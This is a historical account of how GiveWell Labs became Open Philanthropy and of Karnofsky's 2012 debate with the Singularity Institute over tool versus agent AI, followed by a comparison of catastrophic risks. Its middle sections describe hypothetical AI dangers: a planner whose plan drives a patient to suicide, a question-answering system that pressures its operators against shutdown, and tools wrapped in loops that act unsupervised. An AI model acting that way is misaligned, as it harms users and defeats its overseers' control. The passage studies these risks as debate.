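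In those areas they kept one list of priorities and divided the work by consensus. If someone brought Tuna a proposal in an area GiveWell was handling, she would pass it to GiveWell instead of evaluating it herself. They tried to share confidential material if its source agreed, and they sometimes interviewed the same job candidates.

GiveWell and Good Ventures remained separate organizations. Tuna was still president of Good Ventures, and Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were still co-executive directors of GiveWell. Each organization had full authority over its own money and staff. If they could not agree, each would act separately, though Karnofsky said this had not yet happened.

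These terms applied equally to both organizations, but GiveWell depended on Good Ventures to fund expensive projects. Donors gave a little over $8.5 million in 2012 as a result of GiveWell's research, and part of that came from Good Ventures. If GiveWell had recommended an expensive project against Good Ventures' wishes, it would have had to find another very large donor.

GiveWell also moved from New York to San Francisco to be near Tuna and other donors in the technology industry. It had five full-time employees and one part-time employee when it completed the move in February 2013 (GiveWell, 2013), and it shared an office with Good Ventures. Good Ventures held the lease and donated GiveWell's share of the space, according to a later GiveWell policy (GiveWell, 2016). In November 2013, Good Ventures gave GiveWell $675,000, mainly to hire consultants to study subjects such as criminal justice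 reform and the history of philanthropy.

The December 2013 blog post *How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs?* argued that a small donor's gift toward GiveWell's research might only replace money that Good Ventures would otherwise have provided, leaving Good Ventures with more to invest and give away later. In that case, the donor would in effect be giving to Good Ventures, so the value of the gift would depend partly on whether the donor expected to agree with its future choices.

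### From charities to causes

GiveWell Labs began by looking for individual projects, but by the following spring its staff were trying to choose causes first. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) called this "strategic cause selection." It meant listing all the causes a donor might work on, then choosing among them by their potential impact and by how little other philanthropists were investing in them. He knew of no established philanthropist who did this explicitly.

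The May 2012 post named four priorities:

- Global health and nutrition came first, because GiveWell knew the field and expected to find good opportunities there quickly.
- Scientific research had produced many of philanthropy's most impressive successes, and a discovery can benefit the whole world.
- Meta-research meant improving the incentives of academic researchers, for instance by rewarding those who repeat earlier studies to check them.
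- Global catastrophic risks, including climate change, threatened so many people that no single government or company had enough reason to prevent them.

GiveWell had examined the work of 82 foundations. Climate change was moderately popular among them, but only two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other potential catastrophe. Karnofsky worried that it would be extremely hard to tell whether projects against such unlikely events were succeeding. Beckstead and a few volunteers from Giving What We Can were collecting information on organizations that dealt with risks other than climate change. The post did not mention AI.

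Karnofsky called the list a starting point and said he was not at all confident in it. He set aside animal welfare because GiveWell's staff were mainly interested in helping people, but sixteen months later factory farming was a candidate for serious investigation. It eventually became one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas.

The work went slowly at first. GiveWell's founders spent much of 2012 looking more deeply at bed nets, deworming, vaccines and nutrition, but this didn't change which charities they recommended. In *GiveWell's Plan for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) wondered whether GiveWell now had two audiences, one that wanted proven charities and another a wider search, and he surveyed GiveWell's followers to find out. He reported in *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013* that more than 95 percent of respondents were interested in or open to at least one kind of research outside GiveWell's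 traditional work. About 70 percent were open to at least one of the four most controversial areas, which were global catastrophic risks and three kinds of political advocacy.

People who answer a charity evaluator's survey are probably more curious than most donors, so the result was weak evidence about the wider public, but it did reduce Karnofsky's fear of losing existing supporters. GiveWell planned to put more research time into GiveWell Labs than into its traditional work. It missed that target because it hired more people than expected and most of the Labs work was too exploratory for junior staff. The people GiveWell originally had in mind for Labs did spend most of their time on it.

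In May 2013, GiveWell formally adopted causes, rather than charities or projects, as its unit of analysis (GiveWell 2013). It defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people involved are likely to interact and a funder needs overlapping knowledge to evaluate the work. Malaria control is one example, because researchers studying insecticide resistance and groups distributing bed nets depend on each other's results.

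GiveWell had learned that projects are hard to judge in isolation. In 2012 it tried to evaluate the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. GiveWell already knew the group's work well, but it still had to survey the other funders in the area before it understood what a gift would add. In less familiar areas, the staff's opinion of a project tended to change sharply with each new piece of information.

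The other main reason was that good projects may not exist until a funder commits to a field. A funder who promises several years of support can get to know the people in it and encourage them to propose work they would not otherwise have planned. GiveWell therefore stopped treating a lack of projects ready for funding as proof that a cause could not use money. This removed an obstacle for AI risk, which very few organizations worked on.

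Alexander Berger, who had joined from Stanford in 2011, led the early investigations into each cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Shallow investigations took about 20 hours, though some took much longer, and medium ones took about three months. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky explained that the staff were adding deep investigations, in which they would make "learning grants", probably with Good Ventures' money. They could learn more about a field by funding people in it than by only reading about it.

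By then they had published ten shallow investigations and one medium one. The candidates for deeper work were labor mobility (making it easier for people to work in other countries), geoengineering research, criminal justice reform, factory farming, open science, malaria control, and the history and journalism of philanthropy. AI was not on this list either. Besides importance, the staff favored causes they could learn from and had a suitable person to investigate.

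In March 2014, after finishing 19 shallow and two medium investigations, GiveWell (2014) planned to make serious commitments in two categories, US policy and global catastrophic risks, partly because its staff now knew how to investigate them. Scientific research and foreign aid, two of the project's oldest interests, would wait until the end of 2015 because the staff were less prepared. GiveWell hoped to choose one to three causes in each of the first two categories, with at least one person spending a substantial part of their time on each cause for several years and $5 million to $30 million a year to give. It warned that it might well miss this goal.

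### A name of its own

On August 20, 2014, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both willing to consider many causes and transparent about the work. The partners wanted a name that did not belong to only one of them and that distinguished the project from GiveWell's recommendations of evidence-backed charities, since the two kinds of work had become so different. Earlier that year, GiveWell had written that it expected the project to eventually become a separate organization.

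At first the new name was, in Karnofsky's words, "only a brand (name, logo, website)". Everyone on the project still belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures, and the legal separation came in 2017.

### Who chose the causes

At the end of 2014 Tuna was one of four full-time researchers who divided up the entries on a large spreadsheet that had grown out of her 2011 list. They called experts, read a few papers on each subject and investigated the promising ones further. She published notes on more than 100 conversations with funders, charities and academics, and in November 2014 she gathered about a dozen policy specialists in Washington to criticize possible grants. Gunther names Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger as the three people who led the selection of causes.

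Within a cause, they later left more decisions to the staff. Gunther described a "50-40-10 rule" for program officers, the specialists who run each focus area. A program officer had to persuade Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger that about half of the grants, by value, were good ideas. For another 40 percent, the three only had to see why the grant made sense, even if they were not fully convinced. The last 10 percent went through quickly unless something looked seriously wrong.

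The couple also gave money without the project's advice, as the 2012 agreement allowed. Open Philanthropy did not vet their $5 million contribution to Zuckerberg's unsuccessful effort to reform schools in Newark, New Jersey.

Tuna has said that she relied on others' judgment about AI. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview about a decade after the first AI grants, she recalled that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health and development. She was glad to have colleagues working on AI safety but "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did". She and Moskovitz trusted the people who saw a large and neglected opportunity, and gave them the freedom to act early. Those grants looked farsighted by the time of the interview, which may have affected her memory, but her 2011 post emphasized poverty, which fits her account.

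Moskovitz was less involved day to day. Tuna told The Washington Post that he had "more of a natural appetite for risk" than she did. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* (October 2025), he said he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but lacked the time to pursue the argument while he ran Asana.

The donors could therefore have blocked a cause by refusing to fund it, and Tuna helped choose many of the candidates. But neither has claimed to have pushed the staff toward AI risk.

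### An early investment in AI

Moskovitz had an early interest in AI itself. On August 21, 2012, Vicarious (2012) announced that Good Ventures had led a $15 million investment in the company. Vicarious was writing machine learning software modeled on how the human brain computes, and had begun with a system that interpreted photographs and videos. The lead investor was Good Ventures LLC, a for-profit firm that had promised all its earnings to the couple's foundation. Moskovitz joined Vicarious's board. He had also backed the company at its launch in February 2011, according to a news report quoted in a Less Wrong post, *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*.

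Moskovitz said in the announcement that the technology could "improve all lives and revolutionize every industry". Tuna added that it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". Neither donor mentioned any danger. Companies print remarks like Tuna's to praise themselves, so hers is weak evidence that she was worried about the wrong people developing the technology.

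Moskovitz told Stratechery that he dismissed AI risk at the time. People around effective altruism considered it a big deal, he said, but he replied, "That's sci-fi, it's not going to turn out like this". He assumed that developers would keep a powerful system disconnected from other computers and switch it off if anything went wrong. He came to think that assumption was naive when companies connected their systems to the internet almost immediately.

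The investment shows that Moskovitz took the prospect of powerful AI seriously four years before Open Philanthropy made the risks of AI a priority. That may have made it easier to persuade him that the subject was important, though he has not said so. He still had to be convinced that the technology was dangerous and that a donor could do something about it.

### Objections to one couple's agenda

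Foundations don't answer to voters or customers, and Open Philanthropy's donors have unusual power because it looks for neglected causes and often becomes the largest funder in the fields it enters. Before it began funding farm animal welfare, the animal protection movement spent no more than $25 million a year on the issue. By Gunther's account, Open Philanthropy then gave $47 million to 50 groups in a little over two years. The money helped these groups win hundreds of promises from food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also shifted the movement toward welfare reforms and away from vegan advocacy and animal sanctuaries. If Open Philanthropy had judged wrongly, few other funders would have been large enough to correct the mistake.

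Tuna defends this freedom as philanthropy's main advantage. She told Stanford PACS that governments have to justify their spending to voters and companies to shareholders, while a foundation can support unpopular work or research that may take decades. She cited the research that led to the birth control pill, which looked speculative when donors paid for it. Independent donors can do great good, as they did in this case, but their independence also protects their bad choices.

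Open Philanthropy responded to that problem by publishing its reasoning and inviting criticism. When animal activists argued that cage-free housing might not improve hens' lives, its staff reviewed the evidence again, maintained their support for the campaigns and admitted that they should have studied the question more thoroughly at the start. But readers cannot overrule a decision they disagree with. Tuna also declined to tell the Chronicle of Philanthropy how much the couple was putting into Good Ventures and the project, according to *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil, 2015).

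Jon Behar, a former GiveWell board member, warned that effective altruism's leaders came disproportionately from groups that lacked humility, experience and other perspectives. Most of Open Philanthropy's staff were in their twenties and thirties, and many had attended elite universities. Karnofsky conceded that the organization was not as diverse as he wanted. Leah Hunt-Hendrix, who founded a network of progressive donors, argued that effective altruists underestimated grassroots movements. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy did fund movements, including groups working on criminal justice and restrictive zoning.

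William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization, told O'Neil that calculating how many future lives a donor could save by preventing catastrophes was "a total crock". He told Gunther that every foundation should spend at least a tenth of its money close to home, where its staff could see the results. Tuna told O'Neil, "We don't think there is an objectively best cause", and described the choices she and her colleagues made as the best bets they could make.

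Ted Miguel, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, admired the project but doubted that one small team could understand subjects as different as asteroids, American prisons and global health. Karnofsky had anticipated this worry in 2011, when he promised to consult specialists before recommending anything. By 2015 Open Philanthropy was also hiring specialists to run individual causes. But its generalists still had to decide which causes deserved a specialist and, in a new field such as AI risk, who counted as an expert.

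Tuna and Karnofsky always hoped that other donors would join, which would have made the agenda less dependent on one fortune. In April 2015, Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger and his future wife, Kaitlyn Trigger, committed $750,000 over two years. Moskovitz and Tuna then had more than $9 billion. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, but it decided to prioritize AI risk in 2016, when it still depended almost entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

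## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 objections to the Singularity Institute and the replies

GiveWell's followers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. At first Karnofsky could answer that the institute worked outside the areas GiveWell covered. Once GiveWell Labs existed, that answer no longer applied, and he had to explain why he still would not recommend the institute.

Karnofsky had begun looking into the question in February 2011, when he interviewed Jasen Murray and other members of the institute, seven months before he announced GiveWell Labs. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky asked whether existing donors should keep giving or stop. He agreed that a "Friendly" AI, the institute's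 term for one whose goals match human values, would do astronomical good, but doubted that this team could bring one about.

Karnofsky argued that if the institute's staff had rare insight into intelligence, they should be able to prove it by producing something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that publishing such knowledge could help somebody else build a dangerous AI first. Their reason was coherent, but it left outsiders with little to judge them by. They agreed with Karnofsky that a tiny chance of success would not justify a donation. They also mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

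### The exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on May 10, 2011, with Amodei taking part, and then exchanged emails until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more and compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the bomb might be so unfamiliar that the obvious way to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky thought the institute's research was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

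Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed less about timing. Tallinn gave at least a 10 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every intellectual task better than people, would arrive within twenty years. Karnofsky said this did not sound unreasonable, but he expected more specialized AI systems to come first and make the institute's theories obsolete, however soon AGI followed.

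In the emails, Karnofsky also introduced the idea at the center of the later dispute, an AGI that would work like Google Maps. The program would go through possible actions, predict the result of each from a fixed body of data, score the results by what the user wanted, and report the best action. Google Maps similarly compares routes and displays the fastest. The driver can take that route, ask for one that avoids the highway, or stay at home. A self-driving car could make the same calculation and then drive the route without asking. Karnofsky came to call the first kind of system a "tool" and the second an "agent".

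Tallinn objected that somebody could turn such a tool into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program. His example was a short loop that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen, then sends that data. He added that rival owners would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human to respond.

Karnofsky conceded that the conversion would probably be easy. He called his imagined tool enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, including control of the world. But he thought greedy owners would ignore research on Friendliness and well-meaning owners would not need it. He also expected people to connect a tool to the world only once they were very confident it was safe.

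Tallinn restated this position as a set of conditions that all had to hold: the first AGI would almost certainly be a tool, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build an AGI of another kind. He put the chance of all of them holding at less than 10 percent because there were so many, and probably less than 1 percent after considering other evidence. Karnofsky replied that the restatement was not exactly his view but captured his main intuitions.

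### The three objections

Karnofsky (2012) set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on Less Wrong on May 11. Amodei, Beckstead, Hassenfeld and Tuna were among those who commented on a draft. Other staff agreed that GiveWell should not recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

As Karnofsky understood it, the institute expected that a computer vastly more intelligent than people might appear within 20 to 100 years. The computer would act to maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every possible outcome, and nobody would be able to stop it. Human values are a tiny part of what such a rule could contain, so a rule written without great care would lead the computer to wipe out humanity. The institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone built such a computer.

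Karnofsky's first objection was that an AGI built on this theory would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal argument for the safety of its design, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent. The programmers might write down their values incorrectly, or the values themselves might lead to disaster. The machine might also have the right values but a flawed model of the world. He quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter, who observed that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers can correct their mistakes and try again, whereas the institute's plan depended on getting an all-powerful machine right the first time.

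Karnofsky's central objection was that the institute had overlooked AI systems that work as tools rather than agents. He described both as programs that first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. In the second step, a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can build a tool by leaving out the instruction to act. People could then use it to study AI safety and test ideas before they built any agent.

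Karnofsky distinguished the tool he had in mind from an "oracle", a machine with goals of its own that its makers confine and question. The tool would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. He believed that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and found almost nothing in the institute's publications to explain why AGI would be different. He concluded that the institute would most likely have no effect on the danger, but that it was more likely to increase it than to reduce it, because it was preparing people to build agents.

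The last objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to go as expected. Specialized AI systems were already surpassing people in one field after another, and they might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or programmers might find that they could not make a system intelligent without also making it helpful. Engineers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by whether it helped people, so in practice the two qualities were hard to separate. Karnofsky thought there was a greater than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

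One of Karnofsky's two 90 percent estimates is better supported than the other. If, as he wrote, people knew very little about the future course of AI, that is a good reason to doubt any detailed scenario, including the institute's, but a weaker reason to be confident that a team with a checked design would fail. Tallinn's complaint about long chains of conditions also applied to Karnofsky's expectation that tools would come first and stay tools.

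Karnofsky listed other common doubts, such as whether AGI was close enough to matter and whether a powerful AI might prefer to negotiate with people. If those had been the only problems, he would have considered the institute's scenario likely enough to invest in. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put money in a fund for later use.

### The organization

Half of Karnofsky's case concerned the institute itself. It had no record of repeating a proven program, so he had to judge the competence of its people. He had read most of what they had published and found no clear answer to his objections. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but Karnofsky had seen no statement from either man endorsing its specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed with those views.

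He also thought the staff avoided tests of their own ability. They believed they had special insight into rationality and were starting a separate group to teach it, but they had few successful businesses, prizes or inventions to show for it. The institute existed to develop a theory of Friendliness or build a Friendly AI, but its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky planned to write popular books. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22 percent of that year's budget.

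Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft and accepted most of this. He thought Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favor. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser added that a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping were "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organization himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. Another commenter, who had seen several charities take years to professionalize, considered the institute's slow start normal.

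In his formal response, Muehlhauser said that the institute had not tried very hard to win endorsements. He added that the leading AI textbook now included several pages on AI risk and a discussion of the institute's work. This showed that prominent researchers took the subject seriously, but not that they thought the institute could solve the problem. He said the blog posts and conferences were ways to find the donors and mathematicians needed for a research team, which would cost at least a few million dollars a year.

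Muehlhauser also defended the institute as one of the two organizations working most directly on AI risk, along with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. But Karnofsky wanted to compare it with every charity that asked for donations. The dispute was partly about how much the cause mattered, because a donor who considers AI risk far more important than anything else has to choose among the few groups working on it, even if they are unimpressive.

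### The replies about tools

Yudkowsky answered the central objection at length that summer. He argued that "show the user a plan" sounds harmless only because it is in English. A programmer has to turn it into a precise goal, such as making the user's beliefs about a plan match what will really happen. He borrowed an example from a Less Wrong reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

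A powerful planner could not work by checking every possible action. Even Google Maps does not examine every route. Mathematicians took decades to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new algorithms along the way. A machine that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs. The plans it found would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user requested.

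People might also be unable to understand a tool's plan well enough to check it, in which case their approval gives little protection. The full explanation for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cure for cancer, doctors may have to take that prediction on trust.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without asking their owners, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. He added that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not thought of tools as the obvious solution either, and argued that the institute could not be blamed for failing to discuss every idea that someone found obvious. He thought choosing between a tool and an agent was itself a job for specialists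 in AI safety, who would need much the same skills whichever they chose.

The two then argued about whether people can make complex programs understandable. Yudkowsky cited the program that won a million-dollar contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations, which blended 107 algorithms and would be hard for anyone to interpret. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made each recommendation. Neither offered evidence about the builders' methods, although much of Karnofsky's case for tools depended on such transparency.

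A system administrator who commented on the post replied with an example from his own work. He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act with as little human input as possible because he had other work to do. He had learned from many errors how to keep the programs from causing damage, but they still surprised him. On this account, people turn tools into agents to save the time spent supervising them, even when nobody is reckless or trying to seize power.

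Muehlhauser similarly argued that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already answered that a reckless team would ignore Friendliness theory anyway, so the right response was security against such teams. This was a good reason to doubt the institute's research program, but it also meant that tools alone would not remove the danger.

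Muehlhauser answered the charge that the institute's scenario was too specific by saying that its case did not require a sudden leap to AGI. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. This version is easier to believe than the one Karnofsky criticized. Karnofsky responded that a broader mission gave donors less to measure, so they needed stronger evidence that the organization was exceptional.

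As the arguments stood in 2012, Karnofsky was right that the institute had assumed AGI would be an agent without properly defending the assumption. Yudkowsky showed that building a safe tool would be hard, but not that it would be as dangerous as building an agent, and in the comments he acknowledged there might be some difference in safety. Karnofsky had much less support for his claim that developers would keep building tools by default. Yudkowsky's examples and the administrator's experience counted against it.

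### What later AI systems showed

Karnofsky changed his mind about this partly because of new methods in AI. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results, so it learns to act from the start. He also conceded that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. In 2012 he had considered both outcomes possible but unlikely.

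Karnofsky did not abandon the idea of tool AI, but he came to see a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He had once guessed that the tool argument explained why so few AI experts supported the institute. When critics later responded to Bostrom's book on AI risk, he saw no AI researcher make that argument. This made him less confident in his guess and contributed to his wider change of mind about the subject.

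In 2011 Karnofsky gave Tallinn the example of superhuman chess programs, which he said came from people writing the right algorithm, not from programs that taught themselves from the rules. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself.

By December 2026 AI agents are common. Developers sell systems that browse the web, send email, and write and run software with little supervision. Many of these systems use language models that first became popular as chatbots, which answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Karnofsky was therefore right that very capable AI could be useful as a tool. But companies soon placed the models in loops that carry out their answers, much as Tallinn had described, while methods for making the models safe were still imperfect. This counts heavily against Karnofsky's expectation that people would wait until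 they were very confident that the systems were safe, though it does not show that agents will cause the catastrophe the institute feared.

### The meetings of 2013 and 2014

Karnofsky kept talking to the institute after it became MIRI. On October 27, 2013, he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. According to the transcript (MIRI, 2013), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should aim to build its own Friendly AI or publish research for others, whether its technical problems were worth solving, and whether it was attracting the right people.

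Yudkowsky had little hope of handing safety results, thirty years on, to an unrelated project that was about to finish an AGI. He thought the AGI's builders, whether or not they worked at MIRI, would have to design for safety from the beginning. Steinhardt thought developers could add safety later if researchers did more technical work first, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

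Amodei asked whether an AI would be unsafe if it included a vision system that learned from data and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with such a component, but he worried about parts that chose actions or rewrote the AI's code, because an error there could permanently change the AI's purpose.

They also disagreed about testing. Steinhardt thought statistical methods might provide good evidence that an AI would behave well. Yudkowsky said he would gladly accept a 99.999 percent guarantee but did not believe that testing could provide even 90 percent. He argued that a system might succeed in 10,000 simulations and fail in the real world, because the simulations could not reproduce the conditions it would face once it was far more intelligent than people.

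The dispute over tools came up again in a conversation that included Amodei and Yudkowsky. According to an excerpt circulated by Brent, a mailing-list contributor, Amodei said people could always shut down a system that only answered questions. Yudkowsky imagined the operators asking such a system what would happen if they shut it down, and being told that nanobots would consume the Earth in 19 years. They would then have to decide whether to believe it. MIRI (2014) reported that the conversation had "located some disagreements".

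Another meeting, on January 16, 2014, was about the choice between existential risks and the wider class of global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky argued that the distinction mattered little, according to the transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He said the rapid progress that began with the Industrial Revolution was recent and poorly understood, so any unprecedented disaster might end it for good. Yudkowsky answered that a 90 percent chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects is still ninety times as bad as a 1 percent chance.

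Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that climate change was very unlikely to cause extinction without a further disaster such as a war. They disagreed about what would decide the long-term future. Karnofsky mostly wanted to protect the progress already under way, whereas Yudkowsky expected something new to decide it, such as an AI that improved itself. Karnofsky agreed that such an AI could come as a surprise.

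The discussion continued by email in early 2014. In the edited version, Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about how much the far future mattered (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014). He said this was because he had found it hard to express his view in the terms his questioners used, not because he had been protecting GiveWell's image.

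## The comparison of global catastrophic risks, 2013 to early 2015

While Karnofsky was discussing AI and the far future with MIRI, GiveWell's staff were studying other events that could set back the whole world, from asteroid strikes to pandemics. Work on AI risk would have to compete with work on these risks for funding. Karnofsky's interest in such events grew out of his optimism about economic growth.

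Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (May 15, 2013) that growth and "general human empowerment" improve the world in ways nobody plans. Quality of life had risen on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution, and many of the feared side effects of technology had faded. For example, American emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, peaked in the mid-20th century and then fell. If people who become healthier and richer then solve other problems, the indirect benefits of a bed net might exceed the direct ones. Karnofsky considered global catastrophic risks one of the most compelling objections to this view, because development also brings carbon emissions and more powerful weapons. He still guessed that from 2013 onward, faster growth would be safer than slower growth.

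Karnofsky thought indirect benefits also weakened the case for always working on the biggest problem. In the comments he imagined a donor choosing between a 10 percent chance of solving a problem that kills 1,000 people and a 0.1 percent chance of solving one that kills a million. Counting only direct effects, the first choice saves 100 lives in expectation and the second saves 1,000. He then supposed that each person saved has a 1 percent chance of taking on the other problem, with the same odds of success, and concluded that the smaller problem becomes the better choice by a factor of ten. By his own figures, though, the two choices are nearly equal. Solving the smaller problem would add about ten people working on the larger one, giving a 1 percent chance of saving a million lives, or 10,000 in expectation. The donor has only a 10 percent chance of solving the smaller problem, so that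 choice saves about 1,100 lives in total, compared with 1,000 for the larger problem.

Beckstead replied that the example works only when a single success changes the world all at once, and Karnofsky agreed. Beckstead also doubted that bed nets would reduce a specific danger more than targeted work, such as asteroid tracking, would. There was therefore still a case for funding direct efforts to prevent catastrophes.

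Eight days later Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed seven dangers that could halt or reverse progress:

- wars, terrorism and accidents involving more powerful technology, including AI
- a natural pandemic
- climate change
- a failure to keep innovating
- a shortage of some essential resource
- an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
- an oppressive government that gains control of much of the world

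He put the odds of human extinction from any of these over the next hundred years at "quite low". He thought that superpowers would be unlikely to use a weapon that could kill everyone, that small groups had rarely obtained the most powerful weapons, and that people in refuges and remote places would probably survive most disasters. He also gave great weight to the possible benefits of growth, such as an end to poverty. He could imagine preferring development to stagnation even if he knew that development was equally likely to end in extinction or in a much brighter future.

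### From shallow studies to deeper ones

GiveWell published a shallow investigation of asteroids in March 2013 and one of volcanoes in June. By September it had almost finished a longer study of geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by reflecting some sunlight back into space. GiveWell (2013) considered the field small and promising, but warned that expanding it might do harm and wanted to learn more before making any grants. In October, GiveWell discussed assigning a full-time program officer to a single cause.

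The staff also looked at the few organizations that studied catastrophic risks in general, which had combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. GiveWell (2014) believed the largest were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which each spent about $1.1 million. It described its investigation as "rather cursory". The staff had mainly talked to Carl Shulman and to Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

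### Why natural risks looked small

In June 2014 Alexander Berger compared the risks in a post on the GiveWell blog. He thought natural risks were smaller than those people create, and supported this with a general argument and data on each risk.

Modern humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If they had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving 300,000 years, or 30 such periods, would have been about 4 percent (0.9 to the 30th power). Since they did survive, the natural risk of extinction is probably lower than 10 percent per 10,000 years, which is about 0.1 percent per century. This argument doesn't apply to risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology, which are only decades old, or from technologies that nobody has invented yet.

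Berger added that observer bias makes this kind of reasoning suspect, because only survivors can look back at their own history. If a thousand species like ours each had a 4 percent chance of surviving, about forty would survive, and each would find an unbroken record of survival and might wrongly conclude that its planet was safe.

He thought the data on particular risks supported the conclusion anyway. The February overview had also used evidence from other species. There have been five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, which is roughly one every 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. The staff said the true figure for humans could easily be ten or a hundred times higher or lower.

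Both arguments are weaker for disasters short of extinction, which GiveWell's definition of a global catastrophic risk included. Industrial society has existed for less than three centuries, so its survival is much weaker evidence than humanity's. A volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers survived might still ruin a world that depends on electricity and trade. Berger acknowledged that modern interconnectedness could give some natural disasters unprecedented effects.

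### The risks one by one

Asteroids were the easiest risk to measure. Berger used a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which put the annual chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million. The annual chance of a smaller impact that might still cause a global catastrophe was 1 in 700,000, or 1 in 7,000 per century. But NASA had found all the asteroids of the larger size and 93 percent of those of the smaller size, and none of these was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The undiscovered 7 percent left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per century. Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) put the remaining asteroid risk at 91 deaths a year, averaged over time.

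Volcanoes were more dangerous. Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815, and the following summer crops failed as far away as New England. Coefficient Giving's *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013) estimated that eruptions of at least this size happen every few hundred years. Eruptions one step higher on the standard scale, which could cover millions of square kilometers in deep ash, might happen every 10,000 to 30,000 years. Estimates for eruptions another step higher ranged from once in 30,000 years to once in 30 million years. Berger put the chance of an eruption large enough to count as a global catastrophe at less than 1 percent per century.

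He ranked volcanoes low because nobody could prevent eruptions or predict them well. That ranking may have been too low, since a donor could pay for better monitoring or for plans to feed people afterward. The economist Sean Brocklebank had suggested larger food reserves and temporary changes in what farmers grow, because temperatures might fall by 5 to 15°C for several years. Berger listed what else could reduce the harm as a question for further study.

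Antibiotic resistance was a growing public health problem, but Berger doubted that it threatened civilization. People had lived without antibiotics until about 1940 and had made most of their gains against infectious disease by then.

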